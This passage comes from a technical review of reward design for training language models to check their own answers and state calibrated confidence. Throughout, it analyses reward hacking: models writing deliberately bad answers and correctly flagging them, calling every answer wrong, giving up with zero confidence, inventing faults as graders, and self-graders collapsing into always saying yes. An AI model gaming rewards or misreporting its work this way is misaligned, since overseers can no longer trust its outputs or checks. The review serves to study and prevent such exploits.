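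SPOC, from Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, provides a more direct test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with three reward tables. All three pay 1 for a right solution, although Last and All do so only if the rollout's last solution is right. They differ in what they pay for the verdict:

| Reward table | Payment for the verdict | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
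|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corr | 1 if the verdict is true | 61.0% | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| Last | nothing | 59.8% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| All | 1 if the solution is right, even if the verdict is false | 58.4% | 35.0% | 6.7% |

The untrained model scored 52.2% on MATH500, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on rewarding true verdicts. Corr beat Last by six problems out of 500. The two competition tests contain only 40 and 30 problems. All scored highest on one and Last on the other, each by a single problem.

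Zhao and colleagues gave right and wrong examples about equal weight during fine-tuning, and they report that this made verdicts more accurate and reinforcement learning steadier. However, a stronger model's verdicts still leaned heavily toward "right". After training, Llama 3.1 70B labeled all 385 of its right MATH500 answers as right, along with 100 of its 115 wrong ones. Its verdict accuracy was 80%, and always saying "right" would have scored 77%. The 8B model had the same verdict accuracy but identified 135 of its 205 wrong answers. Revision added 2.0 points to the 8B model's answer accuracy and 0.4 to the 70B's.

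The training algorithm may have contributed. For each problem, it reinforces one rollout whose last solution is right, if there is one. A strong model usually succeeds on the first attempt, so most of its training examples would show a right solution followed by the verdict "right".

### Revising only after a "wrong" verdict

In PAG, which Jiang and colleagues compared with their own version of SCoRe, the verdict also controls whether the policy revises its answer, but there is no fine-tuning beforehand. The policy gets at most two attempts. Each correct attempt earns a reward of 1, as does each true verdict, and PAG credits the two kinds of reward separately.

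After training with verdicts, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 62.2% of MATH500 problems correctly at first and 65.2% after revision. Two-turn training without verdicts reached 64.0%, so the verdict added 1.2 points. The gain was 1.3 points for Llama 3 8B and an average of 1.4 points across four tests for Qwen2.5-7B.

The verdict also helped prevent collapse. When Jiang and colleagues made the policy revise after every verdict, it quickly stopped changing its answers. With selective revision, the policy retries only the answers it judges wrong, and about 82% of those are in fact wrong (the calculations in this part are this reference's own). Copying a wrong answer earns nothing, so copying is no longer the easiest way to score well.

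Training raised the 1.5B model's verdict accuracy from 30.3% to 81.7%. Before training, the model labeled 52.9% of its correct answers as correct and 4.4% of its wrong answers as wrong. These two shares add up to about 57%, but random guessing would make them add up to about 100%, so many of the untrained model's replies probably contained no valid verdict. If so, part of the improvement came from learning to give a verdict in the required form.

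The verdicts after training are informative, though. Verdict accuracy alone doesn't show how much these methods differ, so the next table breaks it down. The SPOC and PAG rows are for MATH500.

| Method and model | Right answers called right | Wrong answers called wrong | Verdict accuracy | Score for always saying "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2R with step reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 77% | 65% | 75% | 81% |
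| SPOC, Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 66% | 80% | 59% |
| SPOC, Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 13% | 80% | 77% |
| PAG, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91% | 66% | 82% | 62% |
| PAG, Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 76% | 91% | 80% |

PAG's verdicts are the best of these, but revision added only 3.0 points on the 1.5B model. The model correctly flagged a wrong answer on 24.9% of all problems and mistakenly flagged a right one on 5.5%. It therefore fixed between 12% of the mistakes it found, if revision broke none of the flagged right answers, and 34%, if revision broke all of them. As in the one-bit experiment, the model found mistakes more easily than it fixed them.

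Separate credit turned out to be essential. When Jiang and colleagues let the second attempt's reward flow back to the verdict, the policy came to call every answer wrong. The algebra explains why. Let p be the probability that the first answer is right, and leave out any correction bonus. Saying "right" ends the rollout and earns p on average. Saying "wrong" earns 1 − p for the verdict, and then the second attempt earns p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)ρ. "Wrong" pays more whenever

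p < (1 + ρ) / (1 + ρ + δ)

With ρ = 0.15 and δ = 0.05, the policy should call an answer wrong unless it gives the answer at least a 96% chance of being right. If revision never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the policy should call every answer wrong. With separate credit, the threshold is 50%.

Shared credit can also make the answers worse. When Qiu and colleagues added the answer and verdict rewards together, the model wrote obviously wrong answers and gave them very low scores. Such answers are easy to judge, so the model could reliably earn the verdict reward. ADPO therefore computes one advantage from the answer reward and another from the ranking reward, and applies each only to its own tokens. On phone-app tasks, this raised accuracy by 2.8 points when the model used its own scores to choose the best of eight answers.

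On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, ADPO's first answers were about as accurate as those from ordinary GRPO (62.4% and 62.2%). ADPO was better at choosing among several answers, reaching 65.0% with eight samples, compared with 62.9% for GRPO with majority voting.

### Whether learning to judge also teaches solving

Training a network to solve problems doesn't necessarily teach it to check answers, even though checking should be easier in theory. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that checking a long logical deduction belongs to TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can handle, while producing the deduction can be much harder. This argument concerns only what a network can compute.

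Chen and colleagues looked for that transfer in both directions. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics for 1,000 steps, rewarding either only right answers or only true verdicts on the model's own answers. They measured accuracy and solution length on six benchmarks, and separately tested the models' judgement on solutions written by a small DeepSeek model.

| Model | Training | Problems solved | Tokens per solution | Verdict accuracy |
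|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | – | – | 45.6% |
| 1.5B | solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5B | verifying | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3B | none | – | – | 59.8% |
| 3B | solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3B | verifying | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7B | none | – | – | 64.5% |
| 7B | solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7B | verifying | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems hardly changed the 1.5B model's verdicts and made the 3B model's worse. Training to verify answers improved all three models' verdicts, and they solved about as many problems as the models trained to solve them. The 7B model did so with about a quarter of the tokens.

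The asymmetry is much weaker at 7B, where training to solve raised verdict accuracy by 4.4 points and training to verify raised it by 5.0. Although the averages for problems solved are similar, the 7B model trained to verify scored higher than the one trained to solve on MATH500 (74.7% to 70.9%) and lower on AIME 2025 (11.7% to 18.1%).

Matching the solving-trained model may also have been easy. Chen and colleagues leave the untrained models out of their averages, but they report that the untrained 1.5B model scored 52.2% on MATH500 with majority voting. Training to solve raised this by only two points, to 54.2%, and training to verify raised it to 55.2%. Jiang and colleagues measured single answers on the same model and test, and their solving-only training raised accuracy from 53.2% to 61.6%.

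The 7B comparison is harder to interpret because Jiang and colleagues measured 76.0% on MATH500 for the untrained model, higher than the scores of both of Chen and colleagues' trained versions. Differences in prompts and grading can account for some of this gap, and both trained versions scored well above Jiang and colleagues' untrained results on AIME. Still, the two kinds of training may have scored about the same on MATH500 because neither improved the model much on that benchmark.

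Chen and colleagues say the solutions are shorter because the model detects when a step is probably wrong, checks it then, and skips pointless checks elsewhere. They tested this on 1,545 problems. GPT-4.1 rewrote the opening steps of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to include mistakes, and each model had to continue from there. The model trained to verify reached the right answer much more often than the untrained model, while the model trained to solve did so only slightly more often.

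This is good evidence that verification training helps a model recover from mistakes in its working, but it doesn't show that recovery makes the solutions shorter. Reinforcement learning on final answers often makes solutions longer, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, while a policy rewarded only for verdicts has no incentive to lengthen them. The solutions of the 7B model trained to verify may have stayed close to their average length before training, which the published averages don't include.

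There is also a simpler explanation for why learning to verify would improve solving. Ma and colleagues observed that models tend to check an answer by solving the problem again. Suppose the policy does this, gets the right result with probability q, and calls the original answer right exactly when the two results agree. If the original is right, the verdict is true with probability q. If it is wrong, the verdict is true whenever the new result differs from it, which happens with probability at least q. The average verdict reward is therefore at least q, and the policy can raise that minimum by getting better at solving (this argument is original to this reference).

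On this account, training to solve should improve verdicts only when it improves solving. That fits the 1.5B model, where both barely changed. The account can't explain the planted-mistake result as easily, so verification training may well teach both solving and checking. Rewarding only verdicts reached without solving the problem again, as with the substitutions in S2R, would help to separate the two skills.

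Chen and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training:

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Verifying first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating did best on all three models, with gains of 0.9 to 2.5 points over training on solving alone, but it needs extra computation. Training on both tasks in every step, which resembles RISE, lowered the 7B model's accuracy. Three of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems each, so small differences in these averages are weak evidence.

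### Larger models and other subjects

Chen and colleagues didn't test models above 7B or subjects outside mathematics, and they name both as limitations. SPOC's results give some reason for caution about larger models. Its 70B models solved more problems at the first attempt but missed most of their remaining mistakes. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, caught 24 of 111, and revising didn't improve its accuracy on MATH500. The cause could be SPOC's training rather than model size, since PAG's 7B model gave better verdicts than its 1.5B model.

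Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, because a model can substitute an answer back into an equation or derive it by another route. When Ma and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, it caught only 29.0% of its wrong answers, down from 32.4% before reinforcement learning. On StrategyQA, which requires everyday facts, it answered 90.8% of questions correctly, but only 54.0% of its verdicts were true.

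A model may be unable to check a fact by deriving it. If it misremembers a date, it can check the date only against the same memory. In controlled experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models were better at verifying than generating only within a certain range of exposure to the training data.

Tasks that call for an opinion are harder still. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, five models predicted the star ratings of film reviews and then checked their predictions. They revised wrong ratings only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones, and all five were less accurate after checking.

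## How much a true verdict may be worth beside a right answer

Qiu and colleagues found that when a model's answer and its verdict on that answer share one reward, the model can earn reward by writing a bad answer and correctly calling it wrong. Whether the model gains from doing this depends on how much reward a true verdict earns compared with a right answer.

### The limit for a yes-or-no verdict

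Suppose a right answer earns 1, a true verdict earns w, and the sum reinforces the whole rollout. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the verdict "right" is true with probability p and the verdict "wrong" with probability 1 − p. The model does best by giving the likelier verdict, so its average reward is at most

p + w · max(p, 1 − p)

Above p = 1/2 this equals (1 + w)p, which always rises with p. Below 1/2 it equals w + (1 − w)p, which rises only if w is less than 1. The better answer therefore always earns more when w is below 1 (the calculations in this part are this reference's own):

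| Chance of being right | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

If a true verdict earns w = 2 and a right answer earns 1, a model can earn 2 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and flagging it as wrong. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right, which the model marks as right, earns 1.8 on average. The honest attempt earns more only when its chance of being right is above two-thirds.

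When a true verdict is worth as much as a right answer (w = 1), as in SPOC's Corr table, all answers with less than a 50% chance of being right earn the same expected reward. Zhao and colleagues analyse solving and verifying as two roles that each maximise their own reward. The only Nash equilibrium in that game (a state in which neither role can gain by changing its behaviour alone) is a right solution with a true verdict. But if the two rewards were added together, the model would have no reason to prefer an answer with a 40% chance of being right to one with no chance.

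A weight just below 1 satisfies the limit but leaves little incentive to improve on hard problems. At w = 0.9, raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 40% adds only 0.03 to the average reward, which a KL penalty could easily cancel. Without a verdict reward, the same improvement adds 0.30.

### Stating a confidence instead

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish an answer with a 51% chance of being right from one with a 99% chance. A model can give more information by stating a confidence q between 0 and 1. A scoring rule compares q with the outcome c, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The rule is proper if the model gets the best average score by setting q to p, the true probability that the answer is right.

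Absolute error is not proper. With a 70% chance of being right, the average error is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is smallest at q = 1, so the model should claim to be certain. Squared error, called the Brier score, is proper:

average of (q − c)² = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero at q = p.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this score from the reward for correctness. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

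R = c − (q − c)²

The average reward is p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)². The model earns the most, p², by stating q = p, and p² rises with p. So, as Damani and colleagues prove, the best confidence to state for any given answer is its true chance of being right, and among answers with honestly stated confidence, the one most likely to be right earns the most. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so it never earns more than an honest attempt.

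*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by imagining users with different tolerance for mistakes. A user with threshold t ignores any answer whose confidence q is below t. Otherwise, the reward is 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one, which is half of RLCR's reward.

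RLCR changes how much more reward a right answer earns than a wrong one. At a stated confidence q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², a difference of 2q. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence and 0.2 at 10%, compared with 1 under a plain correctness reward. As the model learns to state low confidence on hard problems, it therefore has less incentive to solve them (this reference's calculation).

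### Scoring rules that reward a wrong answer

Being proper isn't enough to rule out deliberate errors. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, adds ln q to the reward when the answer is right and ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. With honest confidence, the average reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) = p − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and largest at 1/2. A hopeless answer with zero confidence earns 0. An answer with an even chance earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, and the average stays below zero until p reaches about 65%.

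Doubling the Brier term causes a milder version of the problem:

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | RLCR | Brier term doubled | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Damani and colleagues give the general condition. If a right answer earns λ and S(q, c) is the penalty from a proper scoring rule, the best average reward rises with p at the rate

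λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0)

This rate must never be negative. For the Brier score with weight k, it is λ − k(1 − 2p), which is lowest at p = 0, where it equals λ − k. So k can't exceed λ, which is the same limit as for the yes-or-no verdict. For the logarithmic score, no finite λ is large enough, because S(p, 1) is unbounded as p approaches 0.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) extend the condition to rewards in which the bonus for a right answer varies with the stated confidence. If honest confidence is optimal, and higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one, the only remaining requirement is that a right answer earn at least as much as a wrong one at near-zero confidence. RLCR just meets this requirement, because both earn 0 at zero confidence.

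They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with several of these rewards. One dataset was a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some paragraphs removed at random. Accuracy there was:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
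| Logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The doubled Brier term reduced the number of right answers by a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts for a model that gives up where its chances are poor. Some responses were just "Unknown" with confidence 0. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell from between 39% and 53% with a reward for correctness alone to almost zero under both faulty rewards. On BigMath, a broader set, the doubled Brier term barely reduced accuracy, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. The incentive evidently doesn't determine whether a model learns the exploit in training.

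Reducing the logarithmic score's weight can make it nearly safe. Tan and colleagues also tried a weight of 0.19, and accuracy stayed close to the level reached by training for correctness alone. At that weight, giving up earns a higher expected reward than trying only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3% (this reference's calculation).

Damani and colleagues had seen the same exploit in a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and could either predict the next draw or answer −1 with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, it almost always answered −1, which gave it zero accuracy and a perfect calibration score. With the Brier score, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly.

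A 7B model trained with the logarithmic score on HotpotQA reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and showed no sign of deliberate errors. However, the test questions came with all the paragraphs needed to answer them, while two thirds of the training questions lacked at least one. A model that gave up only when information was missing could therefore have gone unnoticed.

### What RLCR achieved

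In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-7B reasoned about a question, answered it, analysed what might be wrong and stated its confidence. The researchers measured calibration error by grouping answers of similar confidence and averaging the gap between the stated confidence and the share of correct answers in each group. They also measured the AUC of the stated confidence.

| Training and test | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
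|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The improvement partly carried over to other subjects. On six datasets that the HotpotQA models hadn't trained on, calibration error was 0.46 when the reward was for correctness alone and 0.21 with RLCR, which is still large.

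Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the extra analysis. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 0.09 and used less than half as many tokens.

Other methods sometimes gave better confidence scores than RLCR. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to judge the answers of a model rewarded only for correctness had the same calibration error as RLCR and an AUC of 0.78, but it required a second large model. Fine-tuning on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR matched that AUC, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. The fine-tuned model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this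 raised accuracy to 49.8%.

The researchers also dropped the correctness term and trained an already capable model on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero as it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When they applied the same reward only to the analysis and confidence tokens, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. Under any scoring rule, this separation removes the incentive to answer badly, because the score no longer trains the answer tokens.

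### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Three later papers used RLCR as a comparison and disagree about its effect on accuracy. They are Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*; Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*; and Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*. All the results below are averages over mathematics tests:

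| Source and model | Accuracy, correctness only → RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only → RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 |

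Calibration improved every time. Accuracy usually changed by a point or two, but the Llama model lost more than seven.

In the first of these comparisons, RLCR's small average loss came from the two AIME competitions. It scored 32.8% against 40.0% on AIME 2024, for example. It scored higher on the three easier tests, including 90.2% against 88.0% on MATH-500. We would expect this pattern if RLCR weakens the incentive to solve hard problems, although the AIME tests are small.

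Ma and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. Updates that make right answers more likely also tend to raise confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. Their proof considers only how an update changes confidence, and leaves out that higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. The proof is also compatible with RLCR's theorem, which describes the best possible policy and not how training gets there.

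DCPO rewards the answer's tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for closeness to a target. The target combines the answer's correctness with the share of right answers in its group. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.13. When the answer and confidence tokens were not credited separately, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the calibration error doubled to 0.26.

RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's average overconfidence during training but didn't make the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues trace this weakness to how models state confidence before training. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy samples, so it rarely reinforces low confidence.

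The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model before RLCR on examples spread evenly across the range of confidence. It trains on the confidence attached to every response, but on the reasoning only when the answer is right. Adding this step reduced calibration error on mathematics from 0.14 to 0.09 and raised accuracy from 65.3% to 67.2%.

Lee and Lee's RL-ARC has the model report a second confidence, in its reasoning. It penalises a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. On Qwen2.5-7B, this recovered most of the lost accuracy (56.5%) and lowered calibration error from 0.22 to 0.18.

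The added penalties still give the model no reason to answer badly, but the reward is no longer proper. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by stating 40% confidence (this reference's calculation). Since the models start out overconfident, some of RL-ARC's improvement may come from this downward bias.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR by having the model list several answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. With three answers, each answer's Brier term has a weight of a third, well within the limit. On short programming tasks, the first program listed was right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for a model trained with single-answer RLCR. On medical diagnosis, the first answer was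 right less often than the single-answer model's, at 43% against 55%.

### What the argument assumes

The theorem compares answers of different quality, so it matters only if the model can choose among them and has some sense of which is more likely to be right. Here p expresses the model's own uncertainty, because a finished answer is either right or wrong. If every answer the model can find is equally poor, the reward can teach it to state low confidence but can't lead it to a better answer. However, even a weak model can always give a deliberately bad answer, so a reward that gives too much weight to calibration is still risky.

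The argument also assumes that the answer key is right. If 10% of answers are marked wrongly at random, an answer that is certain to be right passes only 90% of the time. The better answer still earns more, but the model maximizes its reward by stating 90% confidence, because the reward depends on how the answer is marked (this reference's calculation). Damani and colleagues found that such noise could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly.

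*Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that systematic mistakes are worse because a policy can learn to trigger them. If the key always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward treats that answer as having p = 1. RLCR then gives the full reward of 1 for stating it with complete confidence.

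## Rewarding self-checking where there is no answer key

The verdict rewards described so far depend on an answer key. A written proof has no key, because two correct proofs of the same theorem can look very different, and a flawed proof can reach the same conclusion as a correct one. Many open-ended requests also have no single right answer. A program such as Lean can check a proof, but only if it is written in a formal language. For ordinary prose, the reward usually comes from a grader, a language model that scores the policy's output. The policy can get a higher reward by doing better work or by producing work that the grader scores too highly.

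### Training a grader for proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, released by DeepSeek in November 2025, writes proofs in ordinary language and grades them itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built the grader first. They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had a model write solutions, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the solutions. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

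The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score s′. If the mathematicians' score is s, the grader earns

R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise.

This reward doesn't depend on which faults the grader lists. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case. A grader that gives it 0.5 for a division by zero that never happens still earns full reward. Training can therefore produce a grader that scores proofs correctly but invents faults, and invented faults don't help a model repair its proof.

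The remedy is meta-verification, in which a second grader checks the criticism. Mathematicians rated the first grader's analyses on whether the faults existed and justified the score, and Shao and colleagues trained the second grader to predict those ratings. Its rating, R_meta, then became a factor in the first grader's reward:

R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta

A correct score accompanied by an invented fault now receives little or no reward. Checking a criticism is also easier than finding a fault, because the criticism indicates where to look.

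The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also supplied the training reward, so some of the increase could come from analyses that get higher ratings without being better.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent test in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained a proof grader in two ways, rewarding either the verdict alone or both the verdict and the reasons for it. Their meta-verifier could compare the reasons with an expert's analysis of the same proof. Rewarding the reasons raised the share of flawed proofs that the grader rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%, and the share of valid proofs that it accepted from 65.5% to 66.1%. The test had only 94 proofs, so if about half were flawed, the first improvement amounts to two or three proofs.

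### Rewarding the prover's self-assessment

When Shao and colleagues asked their prover to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader could easily find flaws. They therefore added a reward for the self-assessment. The prover writes a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score s′. The grader scores the proof s, and the total reward is

R = R_format · (0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta)

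R_meta is now the quality of the prover's analysis of its own proof. If the format is right and the analysis gets full marks, the possible rewards are as follows (this reference's calculation):

| Grader's score for the proof | Prover claims 1 | Prover claims 0.5 | Prover claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The prover earns more for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and still more for fixing it. The reward gives the proof a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment a weight of 0.24, a ratio of about 0.32. A model can gain by giving a bad answer and correctly calling it bad only if this ratio exceeds 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the prover scores it 0, while a proof with a 10% chance of being perfect, and otherwise worthless, earns about 0.29 on average with the same score.

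The formula uses absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule, so it does not train the prover to express uncertainty. The instructions also rely partly on a threat: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the grader needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by running the grader many times on each proof and having meta-verifiers check every reported fault. Each proof received the lowest score supported by enough confirmed analyses, or 1 if no fault was confirmed. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training.

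For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, each with 64 analyses, and revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. On problems it failed to solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

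These results show that the whole system works, but they don't isolate the effect of the self-assessment reward. Shao and colleagues don't report results for a prover trained without it, and the search used a great deal of computation.

### Later proof systems

A later system did well with a simpler reward. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters, compared with 685 billion for DeepSeekMath-V2. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, with points for intermediate results and a list of common mistakes that deserved no credit. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model, then marked each proof from 0 to 7. The training used no meta-verifier and gave no reward for self-assessment.

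QED-Nano scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 57% when it could repeatedly summarise and refine its work, using up to 2 million tokens per problem. The second score was close to Gemini 3 Pro's. A model can therefore learn to improve its proofs over several rounds without a reward for judging them. But QED-Nano first learned to write proofs by imitating 7,500 examples from DeepSeekMath-V2, so it may have benefited indirectly from meta-verification.

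Grading remains difficult for much stronger models too. Kong and colleagues tested 11 models in July 2026 on 888 proofs of university-level mathematics, which they had chosen partly because graders disagreed about them. This table gives results for three of the models:

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
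| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 gave inadequate reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so for about a fifth (this reference's calculation). Meta-verification is meant to solve this problem. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them for trivial matters such as conventional omissions.

The specialised grader that Kong and colleagues trained accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of flawed ones on the 94 held-out proofs, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5. The largest single improvement came from adding repaired, correct proofs to the training data. The earlier examples were mostly flawed, so the grader had learned to reject proofs too often.

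### When the model is its own grader

A separate grader adds to the cost of training, and there may be no stronger model to serve as one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using the policy as its own grader on tasks that a program can't check. The model scores its outputs against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it both to produce outputs and to grade them. The report calls the scores highly robust and says the method needs few human annotations.

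Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, show how this can go wrong. The task was to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points and avoid a certain word". DeepSeek-R1 turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight, and a grader answered each one. The reward depended on the share of items satisfied. A checklist gives the policy credit for partial progress, and averaging several judgements reduces noise if the grader's errors are not too similar. The disadvantage is that incomplete responses also earn some reward.

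The test instructions came from IFEval, a benchmark that a program can score exactly. The researchers could therefore train with a fallible grader and still measure the true result:

| Source of the reward | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, learning both roles | 400 | 55.1% |
| A frozen copy of the original model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
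| GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0% |
| Exact rule-based checker | 500 | 88.9% |

Without safeguards, the model learned to answer "yes" to nearly every checklist question, whatever the response. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. The product rule shows why it happens (the notation is this reference's own). Let π(y) be the probability of response y and ρ(y) the score that the model gives it. The average reward is the sum of π(y)ρ(y), and its gradient is

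sum of ρ(y) · ∇π(y) + sum of π(y) · ∇ρ(y)

The first term makes well-scored responses more likely, and the second raises the scores of responses the model already writes. With a separate grader, ρ doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so the second term is zero. When the model grades itself, both terms increase the reward, and grading more leniently is often easier than writing better responses.

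A frozen copy of the model can't become a more lenient grader during training, but using one gave no improvement either. The original model's grades seem to have been too poor for it to learn much from them.

To counter leniency, the model keeps training as a grader on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses where repeated judgements mostly agree. When a response fails overall, a penalty also lowers the rate of "yes" answers on items that got at least one "yes". Adding recent responses raised the score from 75.6% to 76.3%, and using eight judgements per item instead of three raised it to 77.0%.

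That is 3.1 points above the starting model, compared with more than 10 points from the external graders. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the runs with external graders were five times as long. It is also unclear whether the safeguards would keep working, since the safeguarded runs stopped at step 100 and the collapse was measured at step 400. The safeguards also depend on labelled examples, so the method still needs some outside source of truth.

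### Rewarding confidence or agreement

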